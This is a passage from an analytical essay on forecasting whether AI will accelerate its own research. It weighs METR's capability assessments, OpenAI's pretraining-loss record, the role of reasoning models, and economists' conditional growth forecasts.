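Models seem weaker at that kind of judgment. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

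The condition about replacing researchers depends on the verdict of the question's hypothetical panel. A real panel would probably find that the condition has not been met today. Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI is not yet fully driving its own improvement, though he thinks it may be less than a year from doing so.

The threefold acceleration is the hardest to judge, because one published measure has already sped up far more than that. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found from this record that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

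The pilot avoided this measure because it misses what models learn after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes the same criticism of using loss to set limits on AI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Models with similar loss can differ a lot in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability.

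Pretraining had also improved very little before it sped up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart and differ little in loss. Suppose that pretraining used to add one unit of progress a year and later training added five. If pretraining now adds seven and later training still adds five, total progress has only doubled, from six units a year to twelve, although pretraining is seven times as fast.

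The fast period in OpenAI's figures may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power all at once. The pilot requires six years of progress in two years, and the fast period has lasted less than a year.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is closer to the pilot's question because it concerns overall capability. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Two years at double the old pace would give four years' worth of progress, still short of six. But METR's comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, while the pilot's was 2018 to 2024, and a capability index doesn't necessarily rise at the same rate as effective compute. Outsiders can't convert METR's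 estimate into the pilot's terms because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Whether AI caused the speed-up is also disputed. METR thinks AI's own research accounts for most of it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's pace of progress had already doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason, and that Anthropic's doubled about a year later. Anthropic's speed-up may simply have come from training its models to reason too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also credits reasoning models with the acceleration it found on three of four measures. If reasoning models are the main cause, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what will happen when AI can do month-long projects.

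News like this changes conditional forecasts before anyone reaches the milestone. After METR's assessment, Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. In his view, a doubling without a shortage of computing power for experiments rules out the strongest claims that such shortages will hold AI back, though they could still appear later.

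Jaffe and Sherburn show how far a forecast can move when one input changes. When they put their results into the AI Futures Model and assumed that the recent trend would continue, the model's probability that better choice of experiments alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. The result also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The AI models' efficiency with computing time has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration.

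If AI beats researchers at month-long projects in 2027, METR could compare its participants' new forecasts with the 20.5% and 18% from 2025. But those older figures wouldn't reflect two years of evidence about acceleration. The test would be much fairer if participants updated their conditional forecasts every few months, because less other news would arrive between their last update and the milestone.

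### Economists and rapid progress

Forecasts should also change when a milestone becomes more likely, even before it is reached. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress a 10% chance, and the median economist on the LEAP panel in February 2026 gave it 20%. Yet the median unconditional growth forecast was 2.5% in both surveys.

The economists' own forecasts imply only a small rise. In the first survey, the median for growth in 2045–50 was 3.5% after rapid progress and 2.5% overall. With a 10% chance of rapid progress, growth without it must be about 2.4%, because 0.1 × 3.5% + 0.9 × 2.4% = 2.5%. Raising the chance to 20% gives

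0.2 × 3.5% + 0.8 × 2.4% = 2.6%

LEAP's economists also expected slightly higher growth, 4.0%, after rapid progress. Using that figure gives an implied unconditional forecast of 2.7%. The actual unconditional forecast should therefore have been between 0.1 and 0.2 points higher.

Rounding could easily hide this. An economist who rounds to the nearest half point would write 2.5% whether her real forecast was 2.5% or 2.7%. The calculation also treats medians as averages, which may overstate the rise.

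The difference between the two figures may not reflect a change of mind. Different economists answered the two surveys, 69 in one and 54 in the other, and the first survey was still running when LEAP asked its questions. People who join a three-year panel on AI may have expected faster progress from the start. Even if both groups came from the same profession, chance would produce differences as large as the one we are looking for. If individual growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the averages of two groups this size will typically differ by about 0.13 points.

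LEAP could run a better test by following the same economists from one survey to the next. If an economist raised her chance of rapid progress from 10% to 60%, and still expected rapid progress to add 1.1 points to growth, her growth forecast should rise by more than half a point, a change too large to be lost in rounding.
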